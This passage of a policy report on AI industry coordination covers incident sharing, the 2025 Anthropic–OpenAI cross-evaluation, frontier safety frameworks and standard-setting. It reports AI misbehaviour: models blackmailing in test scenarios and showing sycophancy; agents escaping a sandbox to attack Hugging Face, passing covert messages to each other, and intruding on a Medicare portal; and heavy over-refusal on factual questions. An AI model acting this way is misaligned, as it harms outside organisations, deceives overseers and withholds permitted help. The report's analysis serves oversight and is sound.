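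Recipients may use shared information only for listed purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and planning for incidents, and ties each to safety or security. These limits make sharing less risky for firms, because a member that used a rival's warning to improve a product would breach the agreement. A breach would be hard to prove, however, since the same engineers may work on both safety and performance.

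The agreement otherwise requires little of members. It is voluntary, and the Forum's published descriptions mention no minimum contribution, so a member could apparently receive far more than it contributes.

There is little public evidence of how firms have used the agreement. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, called the details of implementation and use "unclear". In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It also reported that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity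 requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends.

By May the Frontier Model Forum was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the sharing mechanism was in place. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three publications on the subject between March 2025 and May 2026. None of them gives the number of items the members exchanged, names the firms that contributed, or indicates whether a warning ever changed a release. The claims of success come from a body that the firms fund, and no outsider appears to have checked them. The claims are plausible, since a firm loses little by swapping jailbreaks and all the firms benefit, but they don't establish that firms share the results they would rather hide.

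The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership and to explore suitable arrangements with governments. Any link to government raises a problem that the Forum discusses: firms would tell other members less about near misses if doing so could trigger a duty to report them to a regulator. The Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous, mutual and usually voluntary, from incident reporting, in which a firm formally notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it.

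That argument suits the Forum's members, who would prefer narrow reporting duties, but it is probably right about how company lawyers would respond. Legislators can address this by requiring firms to report serious incidents whether or not they have told anyone else. A firm would then gain nothing by withholding an incident from the Forum.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Two of the Forum's members, OpenAI and Anthropic, went further in 2025 and gave each other access to their models. In June and early July, each ran its own alignment tests, which look for harmful or unintended behaviour, on models the other had already released. Both published their findings on 27 August.

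*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models because the filters would have blocked parts of the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves and may not match what people saw in ChatGPT or the Claude app.

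For the most labour-intensive part, Anthropic used a version of Claude as an automated auditor. The auditor started from about 250 written scenarios, played a user, invented a setting and held long conversations with each model, some of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude scored the transcripts, usually without knowing which model had produced them, and the researchers reviewed some by hand.

Anthropic's tests found no model "egregiously misaligned". GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than the Claude models to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, while o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better on most tests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In a separate set of fictional scenarios designed to elicit misconduct, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter those scenarios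 for the two models, so their rates cannot be compared with those of other models.

In the other half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which prevented some false answers but made the models less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more things up.

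Each company's tests fitted its own models better than its rival's. Anthropic ran much of its work through software designed for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Some of OpenAI's prompts came from testers who had worked out how to mislead OpenAI's models, so those prompts may have missed weaknesses in Claude. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

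The exercise also came too late to affect any release, because all the models were already on sale and GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August, was not included. OpenAI reported that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched problems it was already working on, but it saw value in the less familiar scenarios and in having an outsider confirm its own results.

Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because the exercises take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They think publishing test materials may reach more developers with less effort. A firm can also publish the materials without a partner, though other developers then have to run the tests on their own models and be honest about what they find.

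A commercial dispute arose between the joint tests and their publication. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August because OpenAI's engineers had violated the terms of service by using Anthropic's coding tool ahead of GPT-5's launch. OpenAI described the use as standard benchmarking and safety work. *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Dataconomy, 2025) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests. Even if he is right, the same queries can serve both safety testing and product development, so a firm that gives a rival access to its model has to trust the rival's reasons for querying it.

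### Attempts to repeat the exercise

A contract could specify what each side may do with its access. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies tried to write one early in 2026. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* relays that the agreement would have been legally binding and would have covered each company's commercially available models but not its unreleased ones. Each side would have promised not to keep the other's data.

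Accounts differ on how far OpenAI and Anthropic got in their talks about testing each other's models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks in September as still under way. The Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* placed them earlier in the year, and cited a person familiar with them who did not know whether the companies had finished the deal before OpenAI's hacking incident in July. Both companies declined to comment. Even under a completed deal, neither company could have tested the other's model before its release, which was also the main weakness of the 2025 exercise.

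At a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September 2026, Elon Musk called for xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. He compared the present system to marking one's own homework, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He conceded that review by competitors might be imperfect but thought it far more likely to find problems. He said his rivals had not accepted the idea.

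Competitors have the skill to test these models and a motive to look hard for faults. They also have a motive to exaggerate those faults, since delaying a rival's launch helps their own sales. If every firm needs its competitors' approval, however, they could judge each other leniently in the hope of the same treatment. Pre-release access would also show rivals what was coming and when, which raises commercial and antitrust questions. According to SBS, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has instead backed Dario Amodei's plan to place independent evaluators inside each company. They would have no competing product to protect, but would still need the firm's cooperation.

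### Confidential reporting in aviation

US aviation found a way to reward people for reporting incidents, whether or not anyone else does. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and struck a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular channel for warning TWA's.

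The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report of something unsafe. Analysts with long aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. The analysts remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it.

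People who file reports get protection in exchange. Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. Under a separate FAA policy, a pilot who broke a rule inadvertently and filed a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The FAA may still record the violation.

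In the four-firm example, this protection works like paying the sharer directly. If reporting costs 3 and brings protection worth 4, a firm gains by reporting even when no other firm does, and the host can publish the report to everyone. NASA therefore doesn't have to withhold reports from people who never file one. Because reporting is voluntary, however, the database can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

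An AI version of the aviation reporting system would struggle to keep reports anonymous. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report would do little to hide its identity. The body running the system could protect individual engineers more easily by taking reports from them directly, but it would need a law or the firms' consent to override the engineers' confidentiality agreements. It would also need to offer an incentive to report. The FAA can waive a pilot's suspension, but an AI developer that faces few penalties would gain little from a waiver. Firms would have more reason to report if a future law imposed heavy penalties and reduced them for prompt, honest reports.

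Finding a neutral host might be harder still. The Forum has its members' trust, but they fund and govern it. CAISI, like NASA, has technical staff and no power to fine anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, where several bills in Congress would put a new regulator. If one of them passed, firms might worry that a confidential report to CAISI would reach officials in the same department who could block a release.

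### How the Hugging Face attack became known

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, illustrate how safety information spread in 2026 without a common reporting system. In the first, agents escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that OpenAI then told the public, days after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face therefore knew of the attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI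 could not have warned it in time.

On 5 August, OpenAI's researchers told a security conference that agents in separate test environments had been leaving each other messages and helping with each other's tests since May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents Covert Cooperation*. Nobody at the company had noticed at the time. Members of Congress demanded an urgent explanation of the attack. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

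The Forum's agreement would have covered a warning in May, since model autonomy and cyberattack capabilities are both within its scope. But OpenAI could not have given one, because its monitoring of its own tests had not detected the problem. That was the first failure in this case, and no sharing rule could have fixed it. The agreement also would not have covered a warning to Hugging Face, which is not a member.

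The early explanations also changed. In its first account, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. This supports the Frontier Model Forum's warning that deadlines which assume a finished analysis will produce unreliable reports. It is a weaker argument against a quick first notice, because a firm can tell possible victims within a day that something has happened and explain the cause weeks later.

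Other firms soon disclosed incidents too. On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations going back to April. By mid-August every major AI lab had reported a recent cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led others to search their own records, or at least made it less embarrassing to publish what they found.

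Axios points out that Anthropic's models had not technically escaped. Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access. A rule requiring firms to report every escape from a test environment would therefore have covered OpenAI's incident but not Anthropic's, although models broke into other organisations' systems in both cases. A rule that defined incidents by harm to outsiders would have covered both.

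Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, suggested that the companies could investigate incidents together and agree on industry-wide safety standards before governments regulated them, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Nvidia formed a different kind of group first. In August it launched an alliance whose members share open models, data and defensive security tools, but it did not invite OpenAI, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. If such a group later exchanged incident reports too, without OpenAI it would lack first-hand knowledge of the attack that prompted the alliance.

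### How the Medicare portal incident became known

The second incident took much longer to become public, at least 12 weeks. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal that reports statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the incident on 23 September, according to Fladgate. Days later OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving US federal agencies.

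Fladgate does not give the dates when OpenAI discovered the intrusion and when Australian officials first heard of it. Those dates would help show what went wrong. If OpenAI knew in June and told nobody, the duty of rapid notification that Australia now plans to impose would have shortened the delay. If it found out only in September while searching old records, it needed better monitoring. If it told the Australian government promptly, officials also kept quiet for part of the time, perhaps for good security reasons.

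To be useful in a case like this one, SAFA's planned rules on incident reporting would have to set two deadlines that run from when a firm discovers an intrusion, one for telling the victim and one for telling other developers. The rules would also have to require firms to log enough of their agents' activity to discover intrusions.

The number of incidents makes it hard to decide what to report. Fladgate, citing Axios, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds, from evading monitoring to setting up unauthorised channels of communication. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that voluntary sharing suits near misses better. Aviation's experience suggests that a body collecting reports can handle large numbers if it has enough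 skilled people to read them. NASA received roughly 100,000 aviation reports in a typical recent year, most of them about events that hurt nobody.

Reporting rules can miss many incidents if they define the term narrowly. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. All but one of the events it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injured nobody might not qualify.

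International promises have so far left these definitions open. On 9 November 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, joined governments in a declaration announced by the French presidency. It supports better incident reporting and a public directory of non-sensitive test results. The French announcement specified no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

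## How common standards are agreed across firms with different rules

Firms that exchange test results and incident reports learn less from them if they disagree about which results are alarming. The leading developers disagree because each has written a safety framework with its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. A coordinating body that wants a common standard has to start from those documents. Cyber attack is a useful capability to compare across frameworks because in September 2026 OpenAI gave a model its highest cyber rating for the first time.

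### Three frameworks on cyber attack

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes a bottleneck that limits cyber attacks today, for instance by running a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

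OpenAI looks for these abilities with tests it can repeat often, and checks those tests with slower studies. A model that reaches High needs protection against theft while OpenAI develops it, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also decides when the halt can end.

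Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level. A model reaches it when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Before a new frontier model's first outside release, the company runs early-warning tests. It sets an alert threshold that a model is intended to cross before reaching the level, and then prepares a response. If a model is at the level, the company must have a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it. Google DeepMind does not require these release safeguards for internal use or further training, though it recommends a minimum level of security against theft.

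The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyber attacks, which Anthropic covers in a separate compliance framework written to satisfy California law. That framework sorts capabilities into tiers. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

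| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic (main policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Cyber thresholds | High and Critical | One level | None |
| What triggers them | Capability tests and expert judgement | Early-warning tests, with an alert set below the level | No cyber test specified |
| Before outside release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards and a safety case | No rule specific to cyber |
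| During development | Security controls at High; a halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | Security against theft | No rule specific to cyber |

### What the Astra rating would mean elsewhere

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. It ran more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that the model met the Critical threshold.

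A model rated Critical can still be released. On 5 November OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown.

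Google DeepMind could not give such models an equivalent rating because its framework has only one cyber level. Astra would almost certainly reach that level, but some models that OpenAI rates only High probably would too. A model at that level would need a safety case before release, but its training could continue.

The two companies also judge the danger differently. Google DeepMind thinks that automated defence and social adaptation would reduce the effects of a stolen cyber model, so the benefits of stricter security probably don't outweigh the harm to innovation. OpenAI worries that a single attacker with a Critical model could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems. They disagree partly about how quickly defenders can respond, so better tests would not settle the matter.

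Anthropic's main policy has no cyber rating. The company could still analyse an Astra-like model in one of the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, because the reports must cover the policy's four threats but can also cover others. But the policy would not require an earlier analysis because of a jump in cyber ability alone. The tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework are closer to an equivalent rating, but they do not include OpenAI's rule on halting development.

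The same result, a model breaking into a simulated network, could therefore halt development under one framework, require a safety case under another, and lead to a discussion in a periodic report under the third. OpenAI's framework may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

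All three frameworks let a firm take its rivals' behaviour into account. Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI might "adjust" its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). The company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. No outsider has to agree that OpenAI has met these conditions.

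Google DeepMind compares itself with other developers in its ordinary decisions. When judging whether a release is acceptable, it may consider that a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, so its own release would add little danger. It may also accept a lower level of security if other developers apply the same level to similar models. Weaker rival safeguards are among the factors it lists for misuse, which includes cyber attack, but not among those it lists for models that speed up AI research.

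Anthropic made the largest change. Before February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the relevant threshold or the required safeguards were in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. But a footnote in the policy's October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

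The version of 24 February 2026 made that exception the basis of the policy. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

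An appendix sets out how Anthropic would still respond to its competitors. If it has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes its lead is significant. If all the competitors at the same level have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. These two promises apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so a model with Astra's cyber abilities would not trigger either unless it also crossed that threshold. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard when it could do so at similar cost, though not necessarily to delay.

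Anthropic also made it harder for its executives to justify going ahead by pointing to a rival's conduct. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

These clauses permit a firm to relax its safeguards but do not oblige it to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026. It also moved the start of its next training run from November to January without waiting for its rivals, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei described a six-week delay as substantial, since the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.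 He also called for legislation on the pace of development, which suggests that he does not expect firms to keep delaying work on their own.

### Why a common minimum might help

The clauses share the argument that a safeguard burdens the firm that adopts it, and protects the public less if people can get the same dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power for training or serving customers.

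In September, OpenAI argued that international standards could solve collective action problems by setting "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. For example, if every frontier developer had to monitor its Critical-level models to the same standard, each would bear a similar burden, and none could justify dropping the monitoring by pointing to a rival that doesn't monitor its models.

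The argument for a common minimum weakens if an important developer stays outside it. Mathur puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so a minimum that bound only American firms would leave them a real but temporary reason to cite foreign competition. Firms also need to know that their rivals comply. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on "strong evidence" about those competitors' safeguards, which a coordinating body could collect more easily than a rival firm.

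A common minimum could also lower standards at the firms that now exceed it. Google DeepMind's security rule, for example, lets the company justify a lower level of protection by showing that it matches the rest of the industry. A published minimum would make that easier to show. A coordinating body could reduce this risk by requiring firms to explain publicly any decision to weaken a safeguard, even if they remain above the minimum.

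### From scope to revision

Firms setting a common standard must first agree on its scope. For a cyber standard, they would have to decide which models it covered and whether it applied to internal use or only to public release. The second decision would determine which firm had to change more, because OpenAI's framework already restricts development at the Critical level, while Google DeepMind's misuse rules concentrate on outside release.

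A small group then writes a draft. The draft would have to replace phrases such as OpenAI's "many hardened real-world critical systems" with wording that two testing teams could apply in the same way. It might name 20 types of system, set a computing budget for each attempt and specify how much human help is allowed. It would also need rules on how hard testers must try to draw out a model's full ability.

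During the comment period, other firms, outside researchers and possibly the public send objections. Comments have more influence if the drafters must answer each one in writing, since a firm can then see whether they rejected its point or overlooked it. The members then vote or seek consensus. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it.

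After a consortium votes for a standard, each firm still has to change its own framework to adopt it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would have to propose the change, and the board would approve it in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff would then have to rewrite test procedures, reserve computing power and change the launch schedule. Once the standard is in the published framework, California's SB 53 gives it some legal force.

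The last step is revising the standards, which AI firms need to do far more often than firms in most industries. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It changed its definition of the automated-research threshold in both April and July, and admitted that the threshold had been hard to apply. A typical ISO standard takes about three years to develop. If five firms had to agree to every correction, a cyber test could be obsolete before they approved a change to it.

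A standard could avoid much of that delay by setting the principle and leaving the test details to an annex that a technical committee can update. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about its own rules in 2024, when it stopped specifying evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them. The committee would still need limits, because a small change to a test can let a model pass that would otherwise have failed.

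The signatories of the White House accord will face these problems soon, since their minimum standards are due in January 2027. Business Standard reports that the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The accord does not specify a common auditor or a single testing method.

### How the voting rule changes the result

Suppose five firms are setting a minimum delay between the end of testing and the release of any model with Critical cyber abilities. The delay would give software makers time to fix flaws the model found. The longest delays the five firms will accept are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 weeks respectively, and each firm votes for any delay up to its maximum.

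| Votes needed | Longest delay that passes | Firms that vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 weeks | All five |
| 4 of 5 | 1 week | Those accepting 1, 2, 4 and 6 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 weeks | Those accepting 2, 4 and 6 |

If all five firms must agree, the least willing firm can veto any required wait, so the standard changes nothing. If four votes are enough, the required wait is one week, because that is the longest the fourth firm will accept. If three are enough, it is two weeks, the longest the middle firm will accept. The two most cautious firms can't get a longer requirement under any of these rules, but they can wait longer voluntarily.

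A lower voting requirement produces a longer delay only if the outvoted firms comply. Under the three-vote rule, the firm that wanted no delay and the firm that wanted one week could resign from a consortium and release when they liked. If the firm in the middle had accepted two weeks only on condition that every rival waited too, it would also withdraw, leaving two firms delaying. The clauses about rivals in the firms' own frameworks depend on the same kind of condition.

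Adding independent members also changes the result. If two outside experts who favour four weeks join the five firms, a majority is four of the seven votes. The experts and the firms that accept four and six weeks can then pass a four-week delay, although no firm has changed its mind. The firms would probably resist giving outsiders such votes, but might accept them on narrower questions, such as whether a test is sound.

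The members can also bargain over what the delay covers. The firm that refuses any delay might accept one week if it could still give vetted security researchers access during that week, much as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. This would protect some of its revenue and let the researchers start fixing flaws.

### The Forum's technical reports

The Frontier Model Forum's staff write its technical reports with specialists from the member firms. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers test for abilities that could help with biological weapons, cyber attacks or dangerous autonomous behaviour. It summarises emerging practice across the field without attributing methods to particular companies. Members can object during drafting, while outsiders have no vote on a report and can mainly criticise it after publication.

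Members do not have to adopt the Forum's reports, but the Forum can still influence what they test. OpenAI's framework lists the Forum as a source of feedback for deciding which capabilities present a severe risk. Google DeepMind cites the Forum's technical reports among the sources that informed its framework, and considers information from industry forums when it reviews the document. A Forum report can therefore give a safety team a better test and help it argue for that test internally. The firm still chooses the threshold and decides what happens when a model crosses it.

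### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models meet their legal duties. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs to write it. Work began on 30 September 2024 with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups. The experts published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025.

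Participants could object to each draft but did not vote on the result. The Commission and the member states then judged whether the Code was adequate, and each company chose whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A firm can also sign only part of the Code, as xAI did with the chapter on safety and security.

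That chapter applies to the most capable models. Each signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The firm defines tiers of risk, tests its models against them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable after allowing a safety margin. If it isn't, the firm must take further measures before going ahead. Each signatory must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and, with some exceptions, involve independent outside evaluators.

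The Code thus sets the questions that every signatory must answer but lets each firm set its own cyber thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could both comply while disagreeing about whether Astra needs a rating above High. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. A company that declines to sign has the same duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

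At least one firm has adopted the Code's risk categories in its internal rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which supplements its Preparedness Framework, has risk tiers for the same four risks as the Code: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its main steps also follow the Code's sequence of identifying a risk, analysing it and deciding whether to accept it. OpenAI's staff now have to assess manipulation and loss of control as separate categories, neither of which is a tracked category with its own threshold in the older Preparedness Framework.

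Google DeepMind's framework has moved in a similar direction. In September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, the company announced a version that described how it identifies risks, analyses capabilities and decides whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). The timing is consistent with the Code having influenced this version but doesn't prove it, because the company had been revising its framework since 2024 and its staff could follow the Code's earlier drafts.

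### The Appia Foundation's specifications

The Appia Foundation is further removed from decisions to release frontier models. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many shared software projects, launched it on 17 June. *Google, Microsoft offer specs to help you prove your AI is behaving* reports that Appia has stressed that its specifications are not standards, which are set by recognised bodies such as ISO. One layer of specifications sets out the requirements a system must meet, and another helps an assessor check whether it meets them, according to Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI*.

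Appia's members write the specifications in working groups that are open to all members but closed to outside companies. Nemko Digital, which belongs to a testing and certification company, lists 13 founding members. They include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, customers such as Mastercard and Siemens, and Armilla AI, which insures AI risks. Anthropic is not on the list. Nemko encourages firms to join early so they can shape the criteria "while they are still taking form".

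Adopting Appia's specifications would mostly affect how a firm documents and sells its systems. Business partners already ask for evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and when choosing suppliers, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Creates the Appia Foundation to Establish Standardized Specifications*. Fagioli explains in *Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI Back Linux Foundation's Appia AI Standards Initiative* that a developer could prepare evidence once and companies further along the supply chain could reuse it, avoiding duplicate assessments. Unlike the Forum's reports, a customer that refuses to buy without this evidence gives the firm a commercial reason to comply.

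OpenAI treats Appia's work as a complement to its own frameworks. An Appia specification might help an auditor check whether OpenAI ran the cyber tests it promised. It would be less useful for deciding whether a Critical model is safe enough to release, because most of Appia's customers and assessors work with ordinary commercial systems.

### Do large firms write standards to suit themselves?

Critics of industry-led standards argue that the firms with the most staff attend the most meetings and choose tests their products already pass. These firms can also write requirements that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The criticism applies most to the Forum's reports, because the Forum's members fund it and help write them. It applies less to Appia, where industrial customers and insurers want reliable evidence about the products they buy or cover. But certification companies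 also sit in Appia's working groups, and they may profit from more elaborate assessments whether or not these improve safety.

Using independent drafters did not end concerns about industry influence on the EU Code. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had received privileged access, including special workshops with the chairs, while other participants had fewer chances to contribute. The third draft also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to an optional list, despite objections from civil society groups. However, the final Code still included outside evaluation and was demanding enough that Meta rejected it.

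The firms reply that they have the expertise. Their engineers know how to draw out a model's abilities, which tests are out of date, and which safeguards attackers get around most easily. An outsider without access to the models could write a cyber test that every frontier model passes easily or that no laboratory can run reliably. The EU's chairs therefore had reason to hold workshops with developers, although they could have given independent testers the same access.

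Expertise doesn't settle how much danger to accept. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have excellent specialists, yet OpenAI's main framework sets two cyber thresholds, Google DeepMind's sets one and Anthropic's sets none. Part of the difference comes from judgements about cost, competition and the public's exposure to harm. A firm's engineers have no special authority on these questions, and they have a direct financial interest in the answers.

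A coordinating body could let the firms' specialists draft and fix the tests while people without a stake in the next release set the threshold and the length of any delay. OpenAI has proposed a similar arrangement for outside assessments under federal law, in which CAISI would develop common standards with help from developers, academics and security agencies. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Moving the threshold decision outside the firm would address part of this criticism, but the firm would still run most of the tests that determine whether its model has crossed the threshold.

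## Checking compliance and making breaches costly

As long as each firm runs the tests that determine whether its model has crossed a threshold, outsiders have to trust the firm's account of the result. A coordinating body therefore needs a way to check what its members do, and a bad finding must have consequences that members want to avoid. The broadest American commitment to outside checks so far is the White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

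### The accord's four layers

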